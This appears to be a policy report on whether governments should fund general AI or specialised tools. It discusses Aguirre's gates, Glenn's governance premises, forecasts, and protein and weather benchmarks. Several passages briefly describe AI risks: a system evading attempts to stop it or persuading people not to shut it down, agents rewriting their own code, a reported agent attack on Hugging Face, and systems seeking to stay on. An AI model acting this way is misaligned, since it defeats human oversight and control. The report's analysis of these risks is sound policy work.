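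In one such task, a researcher working with Vals, a company that evaluates AI, directed a team of AI agents in a search for magnets that could improve semiconductors. The agents designed a five-element compound that nobody appears to have made and found a second candidate in an obscure 1999 paper. No company would have developed a product to answer that one question. The new compound may be hard to make, however, because its atoms lost their useful arrangement at about 680°C in simulations, and making this kind of material takes at least 900°C.

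General systems are worth building only if the design is easy to scale up and the added breadth does not require too much computing power or reduce performance on each task too much, according to AISafety.info. DeepMind and OpenAI seem to think these conditions hold. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford are taking a different approach. Their company, Noeri, has raised $110 million to build many small models, each specialised for a place, a people or a problem. They say that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform frontier models at a fraction of the cost. If they are right, users could get broad help without any single model being very general.

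Rare tasks are also hard to check. A task too unusual to justify a specialised system is probably also too unusual to justify a careful test of the general one. On TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems, GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49, partly because it flagged some of the official answers as wrong and the experts then found subtle errors in their own work. Confirming this impressive result required the physicists who had supplied the problems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper that Clark discusses in *Import AI 447*, concludes that people's ability to control and benefit from an economy run largely by machines will depend on how well they can monitor and verify the machines' work.

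### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, makes the best-known historical argument for generality. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own expertise into a program get a quick improvement, but the program then gains little from faster computers. Search, which tries many possible moves or answers, and learning both continue to improve as more computation becomes available.

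In 1997 Deep Blue, which relied on massive search, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, the same thing happened in Go with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers found the losing approach more satisfying.

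But most of these winners were specialised systems. Deep Blue played only chess, on special hardware. A general method is a technique that works on many problems, whereas a general system is one program that solves many problems. AlphaFold uses a general method, training a neural network on measured protein structures, to do a single job. A funder could accept everything in Sutton's essay and still fund only specialised systems, as long as those systems learned from data and could use more computing power.

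Sutton does want to go further, to agents that can make discoveries as people do instead of containing what people have already discovered. Large language models are a step in that direction, but the history of chess and speech recognition can't show that one model should both play chess and recognize speech.

Sutton's lesson is also about the long run. He accepts that built-in human knowledge always helps in the short term, and a health ministry with a five-year budget may reasonably choose that short-term gain. Even the vision systems he praises keep a few built-in assumptions.

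### A system that can do research

The most ambitious argument for building general systems first is that they could accelerate science. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AI able to do this was a special case, "perhaps more impactful than everything else". Such a system could also help invent specialised tools, so funders would not have to guess which ones the world will need.

Clark starts from a shortage of ideas. For half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while research productivity has fallen. Training new scientists can take 10 to 15 years, but a company with enough computing power can start thousands more copies of a model almost at once. The world has about 10 million scientists, and Clark asks what would happen if they directed a billion virtual ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that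 AI that can replace human research labour will compress decades of progress into years or months. The gains could include medical advances that greatly extend healthy life.

There is already some evidence that general models can make specialised ones. In a benchmark called FrontierML, an AI agent gets a small budget to produce a working model for each of 21 tasks, in areas such as vision, audio and computer use. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 45.4 points with $10 per task and by 58.8 points with $200. A human researcher raised it by 56 and 66.1 points with the same budgets. In 28% of all attempts, the agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a new one from scratch.

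Another benchmark, TasteVal, measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results on eight AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. After seeing this result, Clark moved his estimate of when AI could fully automate its own improvement from 2028 to 2027.

These tasks take place inside computers, where experiments are quick and the measure of success is clear. Medicine is slower, and Clark concedes that a huge number of proposed drugs would be of little use if only a few could be tested. He thinks the world already has too few laboratories.

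Self-improvement has limits too. In work that Clark summarises in *Import AI 473*, the researcher Toby Ord argues that each new generation of models will take some minimum time to train, so progress can't accelerate indefinitely. But Ord does not find this very reassuring, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

### The argument from competition

The companies' last argument is that somebody will build general AI anyway. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that society could not and should not stop developing AGI forever, and that an autocratic government with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm. On this view, a country that stops alone gives up the benefits and remains exposed to the dangers. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, Clark urged slower development but named international competition as a barrier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic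 Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*.

A country can also fall behind less dramatically, by failing to build enough infrastructure. Clark says he spent ten years telling governments to build power supplies and data centres, but few listened. Most of the world's data-centre capacity is now in the United States, China and, increasingly, the Middle East, and prices are rising.

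The value of a lead depends on several unknowns. A paper on American strategy from the research organisation RAND, also summarised by Clark, lists some of them: whether one country could turn a lead into lasting dominance, whether rivals could agree to hold back, and whether one could suppress another's programme. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, the winner of a race would take considerable risks for a brief advantage. RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open, partly by funding safety research and technology to verify international agreements.

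The companies also want a way to stop racing. OpenAI's charter has a clause about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). So competition explains why a company or country might not stop alone, but it is a poor reason to refuse a joint agreement that others would keep.

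The argument is weaker for the many countries that could not lead the race however much they spent. They can still fall behind by adopting AI slowly, as Marwala worried South Africa would, but they can use frontier models without training their own.

### Whether public money should follow

Even if general AI would be enormously valuable, a finance ministry still has to ask what its own contribution would add. According to CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, private investors put about $96 billion into AI of all kinds in 2023. The four largest technology spenders forecast spending $720–740 billion in 2026, only part of it on general AI. An extra $1 billion of public money would increase that total by about 0.14%.

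The best reply is that if a general system would eventually find treatments that save 500,000 lives a year, each year of delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. A government can't ignore those deaths just because nobody can yet name the victims. But it still matters how much sooner a given contribution would bring the treatments. If progress sped up in exact proportion to spending, an extra $1 billion in one year would bring them forward by about half a day and save about 700 lives. The ministry would have to compare that with what $1 billion could do for hospitals or for a cancer-screening tool that is nearly ready, since delaying those would also lead to deaths.

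Private funding could also run out. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, warns that the boom depends on borrowing and on circular deals, in which large technology companies invest in AI laboratories that then buy computing capacity from them. *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) reports that these companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from under 1% to 10% in two years. If private funding ran out, public funding could sustain important research, but it could also leave taxpayers owning data centres bought at peak prices.

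The benefits may take a long time to arrive. Georgieva thinks AI could add around half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, making the world economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise be. For Europe, IMF research suggests a total productivity gain of about 1% over five years, according to *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a paper for EU finance ministers.

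Clark told the same Bangkok meetings that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, a figure he admits sounds outlandish. It comes from Anthropic's modelling, which assumes that AI models can complete a broad range of tasks on their own and that businesses adopt them quickly. Someone who expects AI to automate research could fairly say that the IMF's estimates are too low. Quick adoption is the harder assumption to defend, given how slowly factories adopted electricity.

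Not everyone will share in the gains. Georgieva expects the overall effect on jobs to be positive, but Kurtenbach quotes her worry that young people who once went into routine professional work will end up serving coffee. The economist Daron Acemoglu questions whether the market will steer AI well. *Do we need to redirect AI* (Acemoglu, 2026), a set of slides for the World Bank, points to the large effects that automation had on American wages between 1980 and 2016. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI promises to spread both power and benefits widely. A government that pays for general AI could ask for a firmer commitment, such as guaranteed access for its universities and hospitals.

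All these benefits depend on people keeping control of the technology. Georgieva compared AI to a racing car that might leave the track and kill people, and Clark replied that it was more like Formula 1 at night, perhaps without brakes. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that Georgieva said AI's risks may exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards.

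Supporters of rapid development answer that slowing down is risky too. It could concentrate power or create a false sense of security. If computing kept getting cheaper during a pause, AI abilities might also jump when the pause ended. OpenAI prefers to release successively stronger systems so that people and institutions have time to adapt.

Clark asks governments to build laboratories, robots and the capacity to test new drugs, not to pay for bigger models. He wants developers to proceed "slowly and deliberately" with the technology itself. Investing in testing capacity makes economic sense because many new ideas would make each place in a clinical trial more valuable. It also suits a government that can't decide between general and task-specific AI, since a trial network is useful whichever kind of system the drug comes from.

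Clark's advice to poor countries is more modest. In Bhatt's interview with him, *Bangkok*, he said that as finance minister of a low-income country he would not spend on expensive power plants or data centres. He would set aside a little to measure changes in the labour market and some for graduate work placements. He would invest the rest in existing companies, or in other ways of sharing in the profits from the supply chains for AI, science and robotics.

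## The case for governing AGI first while building limited tools

Jerome Glenn expects as much from AGI as the companies trying to build it, including cures for cancer and an end to poverty. But he doubts that anyone will manage it well without new laws, so he wants governments worldwide to make it their top priority for regulation, though he does not rank what to fund. He lists the loss of these benefits among the dangers of leaving AGI unregulated.

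### Glenn's three premises

Glenn's first premise is that AGI could act independently. The main danger from earlier technologies was that people would misuse them, so lawmakers could regulate people. An AGI with a goal might search databases, telephone people, and rewrite its own code to gain a new ability. Uranium can't act on its own, which is one reason he thinks AGI will be much harder to govern than nuclear power.

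Glenn also argues that the effects could be irreversible. If self-improving systems became part of power grids and banks, people might be unable to restore reliable oversight. He compares narrow AI to a young child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult. Parents who want to influence the adult have to start before the child grows up.

Finally, international agreements take years. Governments have known about global warming for decades and still have no system that can reverse it. Meanwhile, each company in the race may believe it is more responsible than its rivals and so feel a moral duty to reach AGI first.

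The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes the premise about independent action easy to accept. Glenn goes too far on irreversibility when he writes that humanity will inevitably lose control without regulation. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that a UN scientific brief on the same attack warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. A slight chance of an irreversible disaster can justify a treaty, but it doesn't automatically put AGI above pandemics and nuclear war, which governments also have to consider.

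Some diplomats say new UN institutions for AI would be premature until countries agree on what existing agencies can't do. Glenn answers that licensing systems and a UN agency would take years to set up, and innovation could continue in the meantime. That is a good reason to start negotiating but a weaker one to settle the rules now, because negotiators could easily write a definition of AGI that new technology soon makes obsolete.

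Glenn hopes that shared fear will produce an agreement, as it did in the Cold War, but that process was slower than he needs. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in 1963, 18 years after the first bombs. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the General Assembly to create the conditions for "responsible pacing" of AI, and within an hour President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Glenn was a little more hopeful in an interview recorded that July. Di Berardo (2026) reports in *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* that he warned time was running out quickly but also described quiet moves towards an agreement between the United States and China.

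### Aguirre's gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. His *Statement* (2026), a response to the UN speeches, welcomed the calls for pacing and asked for practical solutions. Glenn would license AGI, but Aguirre would stop anyone from building it until they could guarantee that it was safe.

Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to full AGI and superintelligence, partly by limiting computing power, and to encourage almost everything else as Tool AI. He makes this proposal in his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, which covers what to build instead in the chapter "Engineering the future".

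The scheme depends on three properties of an AI system. Autonomy is the ability to act without a person directing each step. Generality is the range of things the system can do, and capability is how well it does them. Aguirre usually calls capability "intelligence", so that the initials spell AGI. People can fairly easily stay in charge of a system that lacks at least one of these properties.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
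|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| Expert-level model that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert-level model working as an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if unevenly |

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman but can only play Go. The bidding program acts on its own, but only in auctions. A small language model can discuss any topic, but it isn't very good at most of them and responds only when prompted. Aguirre considers these the least problematic kinds of AI. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he would allow them under careful management.

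A system with all three could notice that someone was trying to stop it, work out a way around them, and use skills that its operators hadn't thought to guard against. It could also replace whole groups of people, which would concentrate power in whoever controlled it, or in the system itself. This doesn't show that the system would try to do these things, but a regulator with no reliable way to find out beforehand might not want to take the chance.

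The last row is the hard case. Aguirre wrote before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which can work on its own but is still uneven at professional tasks. Agents built on such models are clearly close to the overlap of all three properties. Whether they fall inside it depends on the threshold for each property, which officials would have to choose. The scheme still improves on the single word "AGI", because officials could respond to a worrying system by restricting whichever property was easiest to restrict. For example, a hospital could keep a very capable general model but not let it act without a doctor.

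Aguirre calls a system controllable only if people make the important decisions themselves and its developer guarantees limits on what it can do when it acts alone. The guarantee must include the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already publish such figures.

The most ambitious way to get such a guarantee is formal verification, proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. In 2025 this worked only for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expected AI to make longer proofs practical, and Astra's verification of the Navier–Stokes proof suggests he was right. But someone still has to state the property precisely, and "a human can shut it down" is hard to express in mathematics because it depends partly on who is in the building and whether the system has persuaded them not to shut it down.

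Aguirre also lists projects for the US government to fund, which he compares to the Apollo programme. They include security mechanisms built into chips, better verification methods, rewriting existing software to be provably secure, and a national programme for using AI in science. Companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised. So he does have an investment priority, although not all of the tools he wants are narrow.

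### Whether a good future needs AGI

Karl von Wendt, a novelist who writes about AI safety, prefers narrow AI more consistently than Aguirre does. In his 2023 essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, he rejects the idea that the world must choose between a wonderful but dangerous future with AGI and a poor one without it. He argues that nearly all technology so far has been specialised. Cars can't fly and helicopters are impractical for a trip to the supermarket, yet the modern world would look magical to someone from the 17th century.

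Von Wendt thinks AlphaFold is worth more to humanity than large language models. It is also safer, because it predicts protein shapes without needing a model of the world that includes itself. A system without such a model cannot work out that staying switched on or gaining power would help it reach its goal. He argues that many specialised systems, working with each other and with people, could cure most diseases and invent new technologies. Controlling them would mostly mean controlling the people who use them, which he considers difficult but probably possible.

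He admits that one aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursued human values, could do things that no collection of narrow systems could, and that building all the narrow systems might cost more. His case against AGI is that nobody knows how to align it, and he suspects that nobody ever will.

Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and he calls this "a real cost". But he argues that new medicines would be of little use if unstable AI led to a global war. He also argues that waiting is safer than rushing, because people can build AGI later and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits.

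About 60 million people die each year, and the harm from delaying AGI depends on how many of those deaths it would prevent. Suppose AGI would save 500,000 lives a year and governments delayed it by ten years. Five million people would die whom AGI would have saved, which is about 0.06% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. If AGI would prevent every death, the same delay would lead to about 600 million deaths, and it would have to reduce the risk by more than seven percentage points.

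People who are optimistic about AGI's benefits should therefore agree to wait only if they think its risk is fairly high, or that a delay would reduce that risk by a fairly large amount. Even if the risk is high, the ten-year delay would only postpone it, along with the cures AGI might bring, if researchers learned nothing about alignment in that time.

### Many bounded services

Von Wendt worries that narrow systems could together form something like an AGI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, took almost the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that a large set of AI services could be as generally capable as AGI even if none of them was a general agent.

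In Drexler's picture, each service does a defined task with limited resources and then stops. If engineers were designing a bridge, one service might propose shapes, another would calculate the loads, and a third would estimate costs, but the engineers would choose the design. Another service would develop new services. AI could then improve very quickly, but through a development process that people could inspect instead of inside an agent rewriting itself.

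Von Wendt also expects narrow systems to be superhuman in combination, but thinks a single self-improving AGI would still outclass them. Drexler thought a set of services could match a general agent, so on his view the world would give up less by not building such an agent. In his chapter, Aguirre similarly suggests combining AI components with ordinary software into a system that is general and highly capable, while no single part comes close to AGI and people can follow what passes between the parts.

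Developers have mostly trained single large models for many jobs instead. People can still apply Drexler's structure when they use such a model. A company can give one copy a small task and only the access it needs, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, then delete its working memory. But the operator now chooses these limits, and the next operator can remove them. If each service were a separate small model, removing the limits would not turn it into a general agent.

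### Why useful tools tend to become agents

The best-known objection to all these plans is a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The word "want" in the title is a joking reference to economic pressure, not desire. Branwen argued that systems that act for themselves will outcompete systems that only advise people, for two reasons.

AI agents that act on their own have an advantage in speed and cost over tools that wait for human approval. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The freedom to act also makes a system better at thinking. An agent can decide which data to look at, which experiment to run next and which calculations are worth the time, so it learns more from the same resources than a system that accepts whatever its users provide.

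Cooling at Google's data centres is a small example of the first reason. In 2016 DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which staff checked and applied. Two years later Google let an improved version control the cooling directly, partly because carrying out the recommendations was too much work. Operators could still take over, and the system stayed within safety limits they had set.

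The cooling system became more autonomous without becoming more general, so in Aguirre's terms it is still a tool. General models, which worry him more, have also become more autonomous, going from suggesting a line or two of code to writing whole programs.

Branwen's argument shows that buyers won't keep AI limited voluntarily, so the plan to build limited tools needs a law that everyone has to follow. It doesn't show that Tool AI is impossible. Many countries require a doctor to sign a prescription even where a machine could issue it faster, and people accept the delay. But as agents improved, companies could make more money by removing the person who approves each step, and governments would find the limit harder to enforce.

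### The Statement on Superintelligence

Much of this argument has reached the public through one sentence in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had more than 15,000 signatures on October 22. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, which organised an earlier statement on the risk of extinction, later reported over 50,000. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. The statement's page later listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō, and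 the total has since passed 100,000.

The signatories agreed to less than Aguirre's whole plan. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban therefore wouldn't cover a system that only matched a good professional at most tasks, though it would count as AGI on many definitions. The statement's introduction is favorable to innovative AI tools, but signatories didn't have to take a view on how general or autonomous those tools should be. The large number of signatures shows that caution about the most powerful AI extends beyond a small group of researchers, but it doesn't show that the forecasts behind the statement are right.

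Critics say that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Bengio reported that most members of the UN's scientific panel are more worried about these current harms. The later *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) tries to address both superintelligence and current harms. Its supporters include unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as Christian and conservative family groups. The text reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats the call for a ban. It also calls for controllable tools that help people at work and at home, an off-switch for powerful systems, and honest claims from companies about what their products can do.

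Aguirre's plan would also require regulators to deal with present harms. He expects even Tool AI to produce scams, deepfakes, job losses and personalized addictive content, and he wants laws against companies that build systems to impersonate people. But a ministry may have only a few officials who understand AI. If they spend two years negotiating a convention on AGI, they can't use that time to check the software that decides who gets welfare payments. The objection is stronger against a large new international system of the sort Glenn wants than against a simple prohibition.

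### How soon AGI might arrive

Glenn expected many forms of AGI before the end of this decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on such forecasts for RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed them and checked their work. The review's main finding is that forecasts made by very different methods have all shifted to earlier dates.

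| Forecast | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site: AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Models based on trends in computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with newer data) |

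The two survey questions sound similar, but their answers are 69 years apart. Metaculus's date is early partly because it uses an easier test of AGI than many definitions do. An older study found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. For reasons like these, Sarma and colleagues trust the direction of the change much more than any particular year.

The surveys are also three years old, and expectations have changed again since the mathematical results of 2026. Earlier this year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

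Patel's reason is that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is now best at. Much of this research consists of trying many ideas and measuring which work, and a laboratory doesn't need a deep new theory if a model trains faster. There is also some direct evidence. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as the year before, and it attributed most of that acceleration to AI. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

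Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that better AI could keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. For a decade of progress to fit into six months, each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find for a very long time before the process ran out. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records his estimate of a 10–20% chance within three years, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and the other guest, put the chance above 50%.

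Other well-informed people's forecasts vary even more. Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety at a US government institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering work behind AI within a few years, but thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in kind.

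Governments have reason to start governing AGI even if Patel is wrong. Erdil's range implies a 10–20% chance of an enormous change before a typical treaty would be ready, and most people would prepare for a flood at those odds. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. But Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause development, so people who agree that the matter is urgent can still disagree about what to do.

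The shortest forecasts create a different problem for Glenn. If AGI arrives as early as Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of it arriving, a UN convention will come far too late, and only something quick, such as a deal between two governments or among a handful of companies, could make a difference. Glenn's preferred institutions are most useful if AGI arrives in perhaps five to twenty years, when there would be time to finish them but they would still be needed soon.

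### If AGI is decades away

Even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, some dangers would come earlier, because a system doesn't have to be general to help someone design a pathogen or break into a power station. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments act on such abilities as soon as a developer demonstrates them, before the product is on sale. To do that, governments need officials who are able and permitted to test the most advanced systems.

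They consider these skills, ways to track AI's progress, and forums for international discussion worth investing in whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Help for displaced workers can mostly wait until wages or employment change, as long as governments have already built the programmes they would need to expand. They also suggest that officials should reconsider a long forecast if AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if more than half of AI research is automated. Anthropic's 26% measures something slightly different, but it is close enough to that second threshold to concern a government planning around 2050.

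If there were no AGI to prevent, strict rules would be harder to defend. Compliance costs could favour large companies, limits on open models could concentrate power, and the rules would discourage research, though nobody could measure how much. These harms would build up each year.

If AGI is 25 years away, Aguirre's proposed ban on superintelligence would do little harm, because nobody could build it anyway, but his limits on computing power and on how far a general model may act alone would restrict ordinary products for all that time. Glenn's negotiations could still begin, since a slow process benefits from an early start, but he would find it hard to argue that AGI should take priority over climate change or the harms of existing AI. Spending on limited tools would be the safest part of Aguirre's plan, because a good cancer test is useful whenever AGI arrives.

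## Whether specialised systems still beat general ones, and which are easier to train

A specialised cancer test is worth paying for only while no general-purpose model does the job equally well. Specialised systems are still far ahead at predicting protein shapes, but general models have overtaken them in mathematics. This is partly because some tasks are much easier to train a system on than others, though that alone doesn't determine which kind of system performs better.

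### What makes a task trainable

Systems are easiest to train when developers have plenty of relevant data, a clear measure of success and an easy way to check answers, and when the system will be used in conditions similar to those it was trained in.

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. Five properties help: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku puzzle is hard to solve but trivial to check. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good.

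Checking matters so much because reinforcement learning depends on scores. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, compares this to practice. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he writes that the system has to be able to start again, make many attempts, and get a reward for the good ones. A developer can collect millions of scores if each takes a second, but very few if each takes a year.

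Wei calls his rule a law, which is a little strong. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them were easy to check, but he notes that a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. The rule also leaves out data and changing conditions, which both matter a great deal in the cases below.

Protein structure prediction is close to an ideal task. Laboratories had spent decades measuring protein structures and depositing them in the public Protein Data Bank, and cheap gene sequencing had supplied a vast number of sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that introduced AlphaFold 2, describes how much both had already improved earlier methods. Sequences help even when nobody has measured the structure, because two amino acids that tend to change together across related species probably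 touch in the folded protein.

The field also had an unusually good test in a competition called CASP. Every two years, the organisers give research teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have only just worked out and not yet published, so nobody can do well by memorising the answers. Teams typically have three weeks to send in predictions, and the organisers choose proteins that are harder than average, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the main accuracy score across 96 targets in the 2020 round. Its typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom.

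Suppose an education ministry wants advice on whether to lower the school starting age. Only a few dozen countries have tried anything comparable, and they differ in many other ways. The results take ten years or more to appear. People disagree about whether test scores, parents' jobs or children's happiness should count most, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the reform. A developer could train a model to write memos that officials like, but that would reward persuasive advice even when it was wrong.

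Some parts of the ministry's work are easier to train AI systems on. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, as programmers do when they write tests before the code. The ministry could score forecasts of pupil numbers against later enrolment, or have a program confirm that every law a memo cites exists. It would still have no correct answer against which to score the central judgement about the starting age.

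Specialised systems are easier to train mainly where good data exist and the large AI companies haven't used them. If a task's answers are easy to check, companies building general models can train on them too. If a task has little data and no good way to check answers, as with advice about schools, a specialised system has almost nothing to learn from. A general model trained on a lot of writing about schools may then be the only option, even though nobody can say how good its advice is.

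### A direct test on proteins

In the cleanest recent comparison, *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading general-purpose models against specialised systems on 180 proteins or parts of proteins, each up to 300 amino acids long. The general-purpose models had to write out the three-dimensional position of every amino acid without using other programs. Every prediction was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the measured structure. *Calpha* also scored a "random walk", a randomly generated chain that does not depend on the protein's sequence.

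| System | Structures released 2023–24 | CASP 2024 targets | Structures released early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold (specialised) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random walk | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

General models from late 2026 barely beat a random chain at a task that ESMFold, a specialised program from 2023, does well. Formatting doesn't explain the poor results, since 707 of the 720 answers were readable. The ban on tools does matter, however, because a biologist with a real question would let the model run a folding program.

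General models can still do useful things with proteins. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) gave them raw sequences and asked, for example, where known functional regions began and ended, or whether a protein had lost the amino acids it needs to function. The models performed well above chance on every task. However, they gave wrong answers as confidently as correct ones, and the study didn't compare them with specialised tools.

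Specialised training does not guarantee success either. BioMatrix, a language model trained on protein sequences, structures and text, scored between 0.17 and 0.25 on the same 180 targets. On the full set of early 2025 structures, it averaged 0.96 for the 15 sequences that exactly matched ones in its training data and 0.28 for the other 185. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, so their setup may explain part of the weakness. Still, a buyer who tested it only on familiar proteins would have overestimated its performance on others.

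AlphaFold's successors show a milder form of the same problem. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how a protein fits together with other molecules, including drugs. It was less accurate for combinations unlike those in its training data, which are often the ones that most interest drug companies. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a sister company of DeepMind, announced a system in February that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in a benchmark built to test this. The system also located a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon from its sequence alone. Drug designers had for 15 years targeted cereblon mainly through one other site. A general model will have to match these newer systems as well to catch up.

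### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is another highly trainable task. Forecasters have decades of detailed records, and they can check each forecast simply by comparing it with the weather that follows. A traditional forecasting model solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere. An AI weather model instead learns from past records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

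The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put its first AI model into regular operation in February 2025. That July, it added a set of 51 slightly different AI forecasts that together show the range of likely weather (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system's errors were 5–15% lower than the physics model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, the improvement gave up to an extra day's warning.

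ECMWF kept its physics model and upgraded it alongside its AI system in May 2026. The AI system uses a coarser grid, of 31 kilometres against 9 for the physics model, and it tended to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones. Most AI weather models also rely on a physics model at the start of each forecast, because it helps turn scattered observations into an estimate of the atmosphere's current state.

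American hurricane forecasters had a similar experience when they first used AI models in live operations in 2025, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). A Google DeepMind model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts did at 12 to 72 hours ahead. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reports that by September 6, 2026, the model's lead over the official forecast had reached as much as 30% at five days. For wind strength, however, the model only matched the official forecast, and the best guide was a program that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

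A forecast's usefulness depends on more than its average accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early predictions jumped back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate an island might reasonably prefer the steadier forecast.

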